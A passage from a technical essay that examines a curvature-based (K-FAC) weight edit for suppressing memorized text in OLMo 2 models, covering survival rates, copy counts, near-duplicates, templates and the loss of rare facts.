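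The assumption of independence is crude because some tokens are much easier to recover than others. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied small Pythia models that had memorized known sequences. They replaced the model's internal representation of a prompt token with one from random text and checked whether the next memorized token changed. Some memorized tokens depended on the prompt token, but others followed from ordinary grammar, such as a closing parenthesis that depends on the opening one. In a related experiment, a control model that had never seen the sequences correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens. An edit that preserves general language ability should leave such predictable tokens mostly intact, but that ability doesn't help the model recover an unusual name or number.

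Whole sequences also differ in robustness. If a few are very robust and the rest break early, the robust ones account for nearly all the survivors at 48 tokens, and 0.93 overstates how well a typical sequence holds up. A stress test that Merullo and colleagues adapted from Huang and colleagues provides some evidence of this. After the curvature edit, the model's output matched the memorized text for 6.6 tokens on average. If each token matched independently with a probability of 0.93, the average would be about 13.

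The stress test also allows a better estimate of how often the model would reproduce the first eight tokens of a pretraining sequence. The 3.4% of sequences that survive in full contribute about 1.6 tokens to the average, so the others match for about five tokens on average. If errors in those other sequences occur at a constant rate, the model would get the first eight tokens right in around 27% of all the pretraining sequences. This figure is rough, partly because Merullo and colleagues do not specify which memorized sequences they used for the stress test. It is well below 57% but above the quotations' 16.1%.

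The edit distances also suggest that the gap between quotations and pretraining text is smaller than it looks. In the 7B model, the average distance is 0.625 for quotations and 0.704 for pretraining text, a much smaller difference than in exact recitation. Both averages include the texts that the model still recites exactly, which have a distance of zero. Without them, the averages are about 0.74 for quotations and 0.73 for pretraining text, so failed quotations are about as far from the original as failed pretraining text. In the 1B model, however, failed quotations stay closer to the original (0.65 against 0.78).

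The quotations are at a disadvantage because their prompts can be much shorter. Every pretraining sequence has a 64-token prompt, while a nine-token quotation has a one-token prompt, and earlier studies cited by Huang and colleagues found that longer prompts bring out more memorized text. With prompts of equal length, quotations might therefore withstand the removal better than pretraining text. Scoring only the first eight tokens of the existing pretraining outputs would remove the difference in suffix length without rerunning the model, but matching the prompts would require a new experiment.

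### The text used for comparison

The choice of settings probably lowered the figure for pretraining text. Merullo and colleagues tried cut-offs between 60% and 90% of the curvature mass and combinations of up to three layers, and evaluated them on memorized sequences from the same source as the pretraining test set. If the model relies on layers other than the three that suit pretraining text to recite quotations, many quotations would survive for reasons unrelated to curvature or the number of copies in the training data.

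The pretraining sequences are also unlikely to be rare. Huang and colleagues sampled 5,000 sequences for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that 94% of the memorized ones occurred at least once in every five million training examples. At that rate, a corpus of a billion sequences would contain 200 copies of a sequence. If OLMo 2 is similar, the test compares two groups of much-copied text, and nobody knows which has more copies.

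A random sample of the pretraining outputs includes two verses from the Gospel of Matthew in the wording of the King James Bible. After the curvature edit, the 7B model still continues the verse about the "pearl of great price" correctly, as far as the output is printed. In the other verse, it keeps the content but changes "the wedding was furnished with guests" to "the wedding hall was filled with guests", which is the wording of some modern translations.

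### Which famous texts survive

Merullo and colleagues also print 50-character continuations of several well-known openings, which they describe as common but not necessarily memorized. The table shows the edited models' continuations for six of them.

| Opening | 7B after the curvature edit | 1B after the curvature edit |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble of the US Constitution, up to "a more perfect Union" | Correct | Correct |
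| "And they all lived happily" | "ever after" | "ever after" |
| "The quick brown fox jumps" | Correct | The dog becomes a "lazy gray dog" |
| First sentence of *Harry Potter* | Adds "London" after "Privet Drive", then continues correctly | Moves the Dursleys to a village |
| "Double, double toil and trouble" | Repeats "toil and trouble" | Repeats "double toil and trouble" |
| "Lorem Ipsum" | An unrelated sentence | Not tested |

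The preamble survives the curvature edit in both model sizes, as well as singular value truncation and BalancedSubnet. The witches' line from *Macbeth* does not survive the curvature edit in either size, although both unedited models continue it correctly. Given "Lorem Ipsum", the unedited 7B model produces an English sentence describing it as dummy text of the printing industry instead of the Latin placeholder text, presumably because so many websites carry that sentence. After the edit, the model no longer produces the English sentence.

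All these texts must have very large numbers of copies, so many copies are evidently not enough for a text to survive. The examples are otherwise hard to interpret. The researchers picked the prompts by hand, and their lengths differ greatly: the preamble has 15 words of context, the *Macbeth* line five and "Lorem Ipsum" two. The *Macbeth* prompt also contains repetition, which may make the damaged model more likely to keep repeating it. And the 7B model's *Harry Potter* sentence would fail a strict test because of one inserted word, even though the model returns to the original text immediately afterwards.

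Copy counts would help, but nobody appears to have published them for these prompts or for the 512 quotations. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents a suitable tool, a search engine that counts phrases of any length in a corpus of trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of all positions in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore adjacent in the list, so the engine can count them by finding only the first and the last.

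*Infini-gram* grew out of a very similar question. Its lead developer recalls in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) that he was studying why large models give the usual ending of a proverb even when the user asks for a different one. He wanted to know whether this depended on how often the proverb appeared in the training data, but had no convenient way to count it. Counting the test quotations in the same way would make it possible to compare survival among those with 100, 10,000 and a million copies, all with eight-token suffixes and the same edit. That would be much more informative than comparing quotations with pretraining text, but it would still not separate an effect of curvature from an effect of confidence.

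### Whether the curvature measurement could register copies

Even with counts, the measurement is limited by its small sample. The curvature estimate uses about 20 million tokens, or one in 200,000 of the roughly four trillion on which OLMo 2 7B was trained. A text with 1,000 copies in the corpus has about a one in 200 chance of appearing in the sample at all, and a text needs 200,000 copies before one is expected. These figures assume a uniform sample. Merullo and colleagues drew theirs from both the pretraining and the mid-training data without giving the proportions, so a text that is common in the mid-training data could be more likely to appear.

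The estimate for a single text therefore depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes it. A text with 1,000 copies in the corpus adds nothing to the estimated curvature if the sample misses them all, but a single sampled copy counts as much as 200,000 copies would in the full corpus.

If each of the 512 quotations had 1,000 copies, about three would appear in the sample, but about 82 survived the edit. For 82 to appear, the typical quotation would need about 35,000 copies. Some may well have that many, but appearing once does not guarantee that a direction passes the cut-off. Surviving quotations that are missing from the sample add nothing to the average, so their own copies cannot explain their survival that way. If the components used to recall them rank high, other texts have raised those components, which would be a case of shared storage.

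The same limitation applies to the texts that the edit destroyed. The edit destroyed the *Macbeth* line, but this does not show that the line's directions are flat on average over the whole corpus, because the sample may not contain the line.

The sample would have to be 200 times larger, at four billion tokens, to contain on average one copy of a text that appears 1,000 times in the training data. Because the Fisher matrix is a sum, one could use less compute by calculating the quotation's contribution once and adding it with a weight of n/N, where n is its number of copies and N the number of training sequences. For K-FAC, one would add the quotation's contributions to the activation covariance A and the gradient covariance G in the same way.

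### How K-FAC squares a text's share

K-FAC would still underestimate the effect of copies in a sample that represented them perfectly. Take an own direction that reads input direction v and writes to output direction u, and suppose that only the n copies of one text have any activation along v or any gradient along u. Let α be the average of (v·a)² over the copies and β the average of (u·g)², and suppose for simplicity that the two do not vary together within the text. The exact aggregate curvature is

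(n/N)αβ

K-FAC multiplies two separate averages instead:

(n/N)α × (n/N)β = (n/N)²αβ

K-FAC therefore gives a curvature 10,000 times too low for a text that makes up one in 10,000 sequences. Doubling the number of copies quadruples the K-FAC value, but from a much lower starting point.

The same thing happens to a shared direction if the sequences that activate it are also the only ones with gradients along it. In the notation of the crossover formula, its value falls from f c_g to f²c_g. Setting this equal to (n/N)²c_s gives a new crossover:

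n = N f √(c_g/c_s)

In the earlier example of a billion sequences, with f = 0.01 and a text a hundred times sharper than the shared direction, the crossover moves from 100,000 copies to a million because it now depends on the square root of the sharpness ratio. If the shared direction's activations and gradients vary independently, K-FAC is accurate for that direction and penalizes only the repeated text, so the crossover rises to ten million copies.

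The squaring is less severe when only one side of the weight component is specific to the text. A quotation might activate an input direction that no other text uses, while the model writes the result to an output direction that many texts share. The gradient average then no longer depends on the number of copies, so the K-FAC curvature grows in proportion to n/N. The K-FAC curvature can even be too high, because K-FAC combines the quotation's activations with gradients from unrelated text.

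### An attempted reproduction

An independent run with saved outputs and copy counts could answer several of these questions. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, by the Hugging Face user omrifahn, provides code and instructions for repeating the experiment on a 1B model, but no results. It includes the 27.7% for quotations only as a target copied from Merullo and colleagues. The instructions also specify an earlier-generation OLMo model instead of OLMo 2. Merullo and colleagues do not state which layers they edited in the 1B model, so omrifahn chose layers 11 to 13 by scaling down from the 7B model.

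*K-FAC Memorization Suppression* proposes ranking components by their curvature mass λᵢμⱼ multiplied by the squared weight coefficient Cᵢⱼ², rather than by curvature mass alone. The ranking then follows the estimated rise in average loss when a component is deleted. In the toy model with weight decay, increasing the number of copies from one to 10,000 raises curvature about sevenfold, but it raises the combined score more than 200-fold because the weight grows as well. An edit based on this score should therefore spare much-repeated text more often than the original edit does, even where repetition has barely changed the curvature.

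## Near-duplicates, templates and boilerplate

Much of the repeated text on the web, unlike most famous quotations, varies in wording from copy to copy. A cookie notice names a different company on each site, and video course pages share a layout but list different lesson titles. The crossover formula assumes exact copies. For near-duplicates, which match except for some changed, added or missing tokens, the added curvature depends on how similar their gradients are.

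### The curvature of similar texts

Suppose that n of the N training sequences are variants of one text. Let dᵢ be the gradient of variant i with respect to the weights, scaled to length 1, so that each variant contributes dᵢdᵢᵀ to the Fisher sum. Let r be the cosine between any two of these gradients, which is 1 for exact copies and 0 for texts whose gradients are orthogonal.

The sum of the gradients, s = d₁ + … + dₙ, is a direction common to all the variants. Its dot product with every dᵢ is 1 + (n − 1)r, so the Fisher sum multiplies s by that number. The difference between two gradients, such as d₁ − d₂, is perpendicular to all the others, and the Fisher sum multiplies it by 1 − r. Before division by N, the curvature is therefore 1 + (n − 1)r along the common direction and 1 − r along each of the n − 1 remaining directions. For 1,000 variants this gives:

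| Cosine r | Common direction | Each of the other 999 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.9 |
| 0 (unrelated texts) | 1 | 1 |

The total is always 1,000, so similarity only changes how the curvature is distributed. Even at r = 0.1, the common direction has a hundred times the curvature of a text that occurs once. As with exact copies, the model's growing confidence in the wording lowers all these figures.

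Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, derive the same factor for a different quantity, the squared length of the average gradient over n documents with the same meaning. To measure how similar such gradients are, they altered each of 1,000 web documents by replacing 5% of its characters, dropping 5% of its words, capitalizing every other letter or translating it. In weaker models, several of these alterations produced gradients no closer to the original's than those of unrelated English documents, but in more capable models they were consistently closer.

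So r depends on the model as well as the text, and the common direction of a set of near-duplicates should rank higher in a more capable model. The measured cosines are only a guide to the r in the formula, because Kazdan and colleagues used the actual next tokens and averaged over whole documents, whereas the Fisher matrix is computed using tokens sampled from the model.

K-FAC exaggerates the contrast between the common direction and the others. The gradient of a weight matrix is gaᵀ, so the cosine between two gradients, r, is the cosine between their g's times the cosine between their a's. If both are 0.894, r is 0.8. K-FAC computes the eigenvalues of A and G separately and then multiplies them. Before division by N², this gives about 800,000 for the component common to all the variants and 0.011 for a component specific to particular variants in both A and G. K-FAC therefore raises the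 ratio between the two from 4,000 to about 70 million, provided that no other text uses these directions.

### Fixed wording and slots

A template consists of fixed wording and slots for names, dates or numbers. At a fixed position, the model predicts the same token from nearly the same context in every variant, so r is high and most of the curvature lies along the common direction. In a slot, the tokens differ and r is low.

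The slots still have something in common, such as that a date belongs there, and with a thousand variants even r = 0.1 makes this shared direction sharp. The specific date depends on the remaining directions, which are no sharper than the direction of a text that occurs once. After the curvature edit, the model should therefore still write the fixed wording and put a date in the right place, but often the wrong date.

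A direction common to thousands of variants is hard to distinguish from a general rule. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, give the example of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow an almost identical template with only the name and a few attributes changed. A model trained on them may have memorized the template or learned how an encyclopedia describes a French commune, and these may not be different things. Curvature does not distinguish them, because a thousand variants with r = 0.8 produce the same value as 800 unrelated texts that all use one rule.

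The single-copy check suggested for exact copies is harder to apply here, because one must first decide which texts count as variants. Leaving out every article on a French commune would remove most of the common direction's curvature, but leaving out only the nearly identical ones might remove little. A more informative test would be to give the model the opening of a commune article that was not in its training data. If removing the direction makes the model worse at continuing the article, the direction functions as a general rule, regardless of which texts the model learned it from.

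A document that is unique in a small corpus, and so could have its own direction, may have many variants in a large one. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) for about 190 million web documents from a deduplicated corpus and measured each document's distance to its nearest neighbour. As the sample grew, this distance shrank along a power law up to about a million documents, and much faster above ten million.

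### Boilerplate in the edited models

Merullo and colleagues print randomly selected continuations of memorized pretraining text, many of which are boilerplate. The table shows six. The printed excerpts are only 50 characters long.

| Model | Unedited continuation | After the curvature edit | After truncating singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | "You've uploaded the maximum number of images" | "the right number of images" | Sentence unchanged |
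| 1B | "allow the following HTML tags in comments" | "allow for two hosting options" | Adds "for", otherwise unchanged |
| 1B | Herbal-remedy warning: "Keep in mind that natural products are not" | Unchanged | A different warning |
| 1B | Next lesson and running time in a video course | Same format, new title and time | Same format, new title and time |
| 7B | List of HTML tags: heading 6, then italic text | Continues with "heading 7" | Unchanged |
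| 7B | Postal address and telephone number in Lund | "Box ID", "Grant number", then stops | Address and number with errors |

Some of these fit the prediction. The herbal warning presumably appears in leaflets for many other plants, and only the plant's name is specific to this leaflet. The prompt already includes the start of that name. In the course listing, the edited model keeps the numbered format but invents the lesson title and time. The list of HTML tags is an especially clear case. HTML has six levels of heading, and the edited model continues the count to a seventh, so it has kept the pattern but lost where this text departs from it.

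Other examples do not fit the prediction. The messages about uploaded images and permitted HTML tags are fixed wording, yet the curvature edit changed one and destroyed the other, while an edit that ignores curvature left both nearly intact. The Lund address could count as a slot when compared with the contact details of other institutions, or as fixed wording when compared with other pages from the same institution, which probably all have the same address. The prediction therefore depends on which texts are grouped together. Nobody has counted how many copies of these pages OLMo's training data contains.

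The course listing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its prompt includes earlier lessons with their times. The model can copy the format from the prompt without having stored it, and it keeps the format after both edits.

Of the ten samples printed for the 1B model, two match the unedited output to the end of the excerpt. That result is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and each 50-character excerpt covers only around ten of the 48 tokens in a suffix. Deduplicating the test set had also removed most of the relevant cases. A few remained (two of the ten samples come from lists of HTML tags and two from video-course listings), perhaps because different passages of one template have different suffixes.

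A proper test would collect many variants of each template and measure the loss on the fixed wording and the variable slots separately, before and after the edit.

### How much a near-duplicate counts

Experiments on memorization give a rough estimate of r. Shilov and colleagues generated 200 sequences of 100 tokens each with the language model Llama-2 7B and inserted a random half of them into public-domain books. Each inserted sequence appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then continued pretraining an existing model on these books for one epoch and ran a membership inference attack, which tested whether the model's loss on the original sequences distinguished the inserted ones from the rest.

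To express the result in exact copies, Shilov and colleagues repeated the training with different numbers of unchanged copies. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, one original and nine variants, each with ten replaced tokens, had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting the original leaves 5.36 copies for the nine variants, or about 0.6 each. They call this per-variant figure the exact duplicate equivalent, ρ. The table gives averages over five runs with the same model.

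| Change to the 100 tokens | Exact copies per variant (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1 token replaced | 0.90 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 20 tokens removed throughout the sequence | 0.38 |
| Blocks shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | 0.53 |
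| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Three other models, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results for replaced tokens. Replacing tokens at the same positions in every variant, as in a template with slots, also gave about the same results as replacing them at different positions each time.

By the definition of ρ, one original and n − 1 variants are equivalent to 1 + (n − 1)ρ exact copies, which is the same expression as for the curvature of the common direction. The two expressions match because a small gradient step on a variant lowers the loss on the original in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. As long as they are small, steps on the original and its variants together lower that loss by 1 + (n − 1)r times as much as a step on the original alone, so ρ approximates r.

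With ten tokens in a hundred replaced, a thousand variants would give the common direction a curvature of about 650 and each other direction 0.35. With half the tokens replaced, the values would be about 190 and 0.8. These figures are rough because optimizers such as Adam rescale the steps. The attack averages the loss over all 100 tokens, so it does not show whether the gain is confined to the fixed wording.

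These sequences were only weakly memorized. Shilov and colleagues gave the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 75 tokens of each sequence and measured how similar its continuation was to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.47 after ten exact copies, 0.30 after one original and nine variants with ten replaced tokens, and 0.19 after a single copy. The results therefore describe an early stage of memorization, and ρ might differ for text that a model already recites.

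Near-duplicates are common enough to change the copy counts considerably. Shilov and colleagues studied 100 sequences that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. From a scan of 5% of the corpus, they estimated that such a sequence also had about 3,000 near-duplicates within ten edits and more than 20,000 within fifty. If each near-duplicate within ten edits counts as 0.6 of a copy and each of the rest as 0.2, the sequence has the equivalent of more than 6,000 copies. A search engine that counts only exact matches, such as Infini-gram, would find about 1,000.

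The same problem affects The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that almost 30% of The Pile's duplicated sequences had at least one near-duplicate with at most four replaced tokens. One sequence in ten had as many near-duplicates as exact copies.

The low values for paraphrases seem to conflict with Kazdan and colleagues' claim that texts with the same meaning act increasingly like exact duplicates in capable models. GPT-4o's paraphrases counted for more than Llama's, but they also kept more of the original wording, sharing an average of 29 four-token phrases with it, compared with 8 for Llama's. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization depends mainly on shared tokens rather than shared meaning, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.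 The two findings can both be true, because a translation may change the weights in a direction closer to the original text's than an unrelated document does, but still do little to help the model reproduce the exact words. The experiments with planted sequences are more direct evidence about recitation.

### Copies with contradictory labels

One of the studies cited for the view that memorized examples are sharp appears to link duplication with high curvature. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, trained image classifiers without weight decay and ranked the training images by curvature. In the CIFAR-100 dataset, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images belonged to duplicated pairs with different labels, as did 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. One CIFAR-100 image was labeled "girl" in one copy and "baby" in the other.

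However, they measured the curvature of each image's loss with respect to the input, rather than aggregate curvature. They randomly shifted every pixel slightly up or down, measured how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changed, and averaged the squared change over the training epochs. This measure involves no average over the dataset, so an extra copy of an image can affect it only by changing what the network learns.

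The contradictory labels explain the high values better than the duplication does. Suppose two identical images have different labels, and the network gives one label probability p and the other 1 − p. Their combined loss, −log p − log(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.5. The curvature with respect to the input includes the factor p(1 − p), which here stays at its maximum of 0.25.

If the two images differ slightly, the network can learn both labels, but its scores must change steeply between almost identical inputs, which also produces high curvature. These steep changes may explain part of the result, because only a few of the duplicated pairs remained among the highest-ranked images with weight decay. Weight decay discourages steep changes in the scores but does not resolve a contradiction between identical images.

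Garg and colleagues note that their method did not flag the many duplicates with matching labels. We would expect this if extra copies make a network more confident, and it counts against reading the result as evidence that repetition itself raises curvature.

Templates contain the same kind of contradiction. If a thousand notices begin identically and continue with different company names, the model cannot be confident of any one name unless something earlier in the text identifies the company. Each notice adds 0.25 to the curvature of a direction that shifts probability between two equally common groups of names, for a total of 250. A fixed word that the model predicts with p = 0.999 adds only 0.001 per notice, or 1 in total, if its score is equally sensitive to the weights. The sharpest directions used by a template may therefore be those that shift probability among the possible names,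 while the direction used to recall one company's name from an earlier clue stays flat.

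## Common and rare facts in OLMo 2

A well-known fact appears in many wordings, whereas a template repeats its wording with different facts. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French capital, Paris" state the same fact but share few tokens. If training on either phrasing changes the same weights, every mention adds curvature to a common direction, and the fact should move up the curvature spectrum as it becomes more frequent. If each phrasing changes different weights, a fact mentioned in ten thousand different wordings counts as that many rare texts. As with near-duplicates, the outcome depends on how similar the gradients are. In either case, rare facts should have the lowest curvature, and the curvature edit should remove them first.

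### Questions with and without a source

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited OLMo 2 7B on closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights, and open-book questions, whose prompts supply the relevant information. They report that it kept 74 to 86% of its original accuracy on closed-book questions and 93 to 99% on open-book questions. Some open-book results are slightly higher according to their benchmark scores.

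| Benchmark | Source in the prompt | Unedited | After the curvature edit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | No | 0.807 | 0.598 | 74% |
| TriviaQA | No | 0.780 | 0.648 | 83% |
| Relations | No | 0.749 | 0.644 | 86% |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia page | 0.760 | 0.720 | 95% |
| OpenBookQA | No | 0.804 | 0.800 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | Relevant fact | 0.888 | 0.894 | 101% |

TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison because its two versions differ mainly in whether the page is supplied. Accuracy fell by 13 points without the page and by 4 with it. Apparently the edited model can still understand a trivia question and state an answer, but it has lost some of the answers. The unedited model's activations support this interpretation. Compared with clean text, TriviaQA prompts activate the flat end of the spectrum more strongly relative to the sharp end, as memorized text does. OpenBookQA prompts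 that include the relevant fact activate the flat end much less strongly, and memorized text activates it about 1.6 times as strongly as they do.

The edit barely affected OpenBookQA, even when the prompt left out the relevant fact, making it a closed-book test. The questions cover elementary science, which many texts explain, so the result fits the frequency prediction. They are also multiple-choice, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. Performance fell most on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, and this also fits the prediction. But the unedited model did better on PopQA than on TriviaQA, which is odd if PopQA's facts are rarer.

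It is unclear whether the curvature ranking causes the loss of facts. BalancedSubnet, which learns which weights to switch off, kept 98% of the model's accuracy on TriviaQA and 97% on PopQA with a similar increase in perplexity, so suppressing recitation does not necessarily make a model forget facts. On Relations, however, its listed score is 0.268 against a baseline of 74.855. Whether that means 27% or less than 1%, the drop is much larger than the curvature edit's. The most useful comparison would be with truncating singular values, which matched the curvature edit on pretraining text without using any information about the loss function, but Merullo and colleagues report no factual benchmarks for it.

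### Relations from rare to frequent

Relations is a dataset of subject-object pairs grouped by the relation between them, such as a country and its largest city or a person and their mother. Merullo and colleagues used it to test whether the edit removes rare facts first. They arranged 26 factual relations roughly from rare to frequent and compared accuracy before and after the edit. Accuracy changed by at most a few points on the most frequent relations, such as country-largest-city and person-band-lead-singer. Accuracy on company-CEO, one of the least frequent, fell by 78%.

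The changes for frequent relations are in percentage points, while the 78% drop is relative to the starting accuracy. A relation that started at 20% would lose about 16 points from a 78% drop, and one that started at 90% would lose about 70. The difference between frequent relations and company-CEO is probably real, but it is smaller than it looks if company-CEO started low.

The order of the relations is a greater problem. Merullo and colleagues say in a footnote that they sorted the relations by how readily the model learns a linear structure for them, which is "not *exactly* frequency". The ranking also comes from an earlier generation of OLMo, trained on different data.

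It goes back to a study with the same first author. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined how a model completes a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". At some middle layer the model has a vector s that represents Miles Davis, and at the last layer it has a vector o from which it decodes "trumpet". Many non-linear steps lie between the two. For some relations, one linear formula still approximates the whole computation for nearly every subject:

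o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W is the average of the derivatives of o with respect to s over eight example subjects. To test the formula, the researchers used it to alter the vector for Miles Davis, aiming to make the model answer "guitar". Causality is the share of such changes that succeed, and a high value means the relation has a reliable linear structure.

They then counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, across about two trillion tokens. In the earlier OLMo models, a relation's average count correlated with its causality at r = 0.82. Causality was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose pairs co-occurred on average at least about 1,000 times in the 7B model and 4,000 times in the 1B model. Linear structure is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a relation's average frequency, though about a third of the variance remains unexplained. It is a poor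 guide to individual facts, since using the linear measures to predict how often a particular subject and object co-occur worked hardly better than guessing the average.

The thresholds also held at every training stage examined, from 41 billion tokens to two trillion. A thousand co-occurrences are about fifty times as large a share of 41 billion tokens as of two trillion. Linear structure therefore seems to depend on how many times the pairs have appeared in training, whereas the dilution argument concerns their share of the data. Ranking pairs by count or by share gives the same order within one finished model, but the two orders would differ across models trained on corpora of different sizes.

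Counting the pairs directly is feasible. Merullo, Smith and colleagues searched two trillion tokens in about a day on 900 processors, and they released the code. The same search should take about two days for OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on twice as many tokens.

Even if the counts were correct, the curvature sample is so small that most facts are probably missing from it, as with the quotations. The star-constellation pairs co-occurred about 21 times on average in the older model's data, so it would typically take thousands of samples of this size for a pair to appear once. The sample may well contain Paris and France, which must co-occur very often. But for most of the range between company-CEO and country-largest-city, something other than a fact's own mentions must explain why the edit spared some relations and damaged others.

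### Other reasons for the pattern

Weak initial knowledge is one possible explanation. The correct answer to a question about a rare fact usually has only a narrow lead over other answers. A wider lead could protect frequent facts and quotations, regardless of their curvature.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo 2 7B without any curvature edit. It trained the instruction-tuned model further on 52 million tokens of chemistry text and measured how much the loss rose on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction data. The loss rose least on examples that were already easy for the base model after pretraining. This procedure does not specifically target flat directions, so familiar material may withstand many kinds of change to the weights. If so, that would also explain why frequent relations survive the curvature edit.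 Comparing only facts that the unedited model answers with equal confidence would largely remove this effect.

Companies replace their chief executives, which complicates the results for company-CEO. Training texts from different years name different people, so the model must divide its probability among them, but only one counts as correct in the dataset. This should make the answers easy to disturb and also raise their curvature per mention, since the factor p(1 − p) is large when the model is uncertain. The dilution argument would then predict somewhat more protection for company-CEO than for an equally rare fact that never changes, so the large loss on company-CEO is, if anything, evidence for the narrow lead. Star constellations are a better test case because they do not change and the older 7B model named them with 84% accuracy despite the low counts.

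A third possibility is that frequent relations survive because their facts share a rule. The same matrix W for country-largest-city applies to France, Spain and Japan, so any mention of a country with its largest city can add curvature to the weights that implement W. The curvature of those weights depends on how common the whole relation is. The facts would then share storage, at least for part of the computation. This explanation fits an ordering of relations by linear structure even better than an ordering by frequency.

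Some of Merullo, Smith and colleagues' results suggest that the rule is partly separate from the facts. A matrix fitted to eight examples that the model answered wrongly worked as well as one fitted to correct examples. At one stage of training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of 42%, so the model could apply the rule before it knew many of the answers.

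But to produce "Paris" from France and "Tokyo" from Japan, the model also needs information specific to each country. It may assemble that information in earlier layers, before the linear formula begins. The curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25 of 32, so it may have left this information intact and damaged only the later steps. Relations with a common rule would keep those steps because the rule has high aggregate curvature, while the model might handle the company-CEO relation with a collection of narrower directions.

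One could test this by comparing facts within a relation. The model presumably uses the same rule to recall the largest cities of France and Tuvalu, but texts mention France's far more often. If a fact's own frequency protects it, the edit should remove the fact about Tuvalu first. If the shared rule protects both facts, they should survive about equally often, as long as the model knew them equally well before the edit.

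### Repeated statements and paraphrases

The frequency prediction also depends on whether different phrasings use the same weights. An experiment on an earlier OLMo model gives indirect evidence that they do, at least in part. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them as they continued the model's pretraining. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, some ten times in different paraphrases, and some only once. Repeated passages came 100 training steps apart, or once in about 205,000 sequences. At that rate, a text would appear about 5,000 times in a corpus of a billion sequences.

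The researchers tracked the probability of a short target phrase in three kinds of sentence: one taken from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and one that required combining several of the passage's statements. Each exposure raised the probability in all three, and the gain then faded. Repeating the passage exactly produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, even on the paraphrased test sentences. Training on one phrasing therefore helps with others, so the gradients for different phrasings must point partly in the same direction. These results do not give the cosine for the Fisher matrix or show that the shared direction is sharp.

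The advantage of exact repetition was gone by step 2,000, when both groups had gained about the same amount. Chang and colleagues also measured how quickly the model lost its gain, as a fraction of the highest level reached. In the two earlier of three checkpoints, it lost gains from exact copies faster than gains from paraphrases on every kind of test sentence. The contrast was weaker in the last checkpoint, after 1.5 trillion tokens, where the rates were equal for paraphrased test sentences and the model forgot combined statements slightly faster after training on paraphrases (0.19 against 0.16).

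Exact copies were forgotten faster partly because they started from a higher peak and ended at a similar level, which makes the measured drop larger. Some of the faster forgetting may also be real interference from other texts, like the forgetting that Hedderich and colleagues found in Pythia.

Other experiments find a larger benefit from variety. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned them from repeated statements, and 36.8% if it had learned them from varied examples. The questions included paraphrases and applications, so they tested more than recall of the statement. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work with synthetic facts,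 which found that a model can answer questions about a fact after pretraining only if it saw the fact in several templates during pretraining.

The kind of variety also matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model learned 300 test facts only as statements. The experiment varied how many other facts the model saw in forms that call for an answer, and tested the model on those 300 facts in two formats that had not appeared in training.

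| Other facts seen in request forms | Correct, list format | Correct, statement ending in a colon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 50.8% |
| 5% | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| None, but 5% with extra paraphrased statements | 0.3% | 6.2% |

The model had already stored the test facts and learned from other facts how to retrieve them. Extra paraphrased statements hardly helped. So when the model fails a closed-book question after the curvature edit, the edit may have removed the fact or damaged a retrieval procedure that many facts share. Damage to the procedure should be less common, because a widely used procedure has high aggregate curvature. But if the model is rarely asked for a relation's facts, the procedure for retrieving them may be weaker, and the relation would then look brittle even if its facts were intact.

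The spacing of exposures also matters, although the Fisher matrix does not account for it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted a comparison task into training data at a fixed overall rate, N examples every N batches. When N was larger, the model saw the same number of examples in larger, less frequent groups, and its loss on the task was higher. The paper proposes that updates from frequent tasks undo what a small model has learned about a rare one before that task reappears, while a larger model keeps some of what it learned. Chang and colleagues similarly suggest that a model cannot learn a fact if the interval between mentions is too long, however long training continues. Two facts with equal shares of the data can therefore end up with different curvatures because the model has learned one of them better.

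### Writing facts into flat directions

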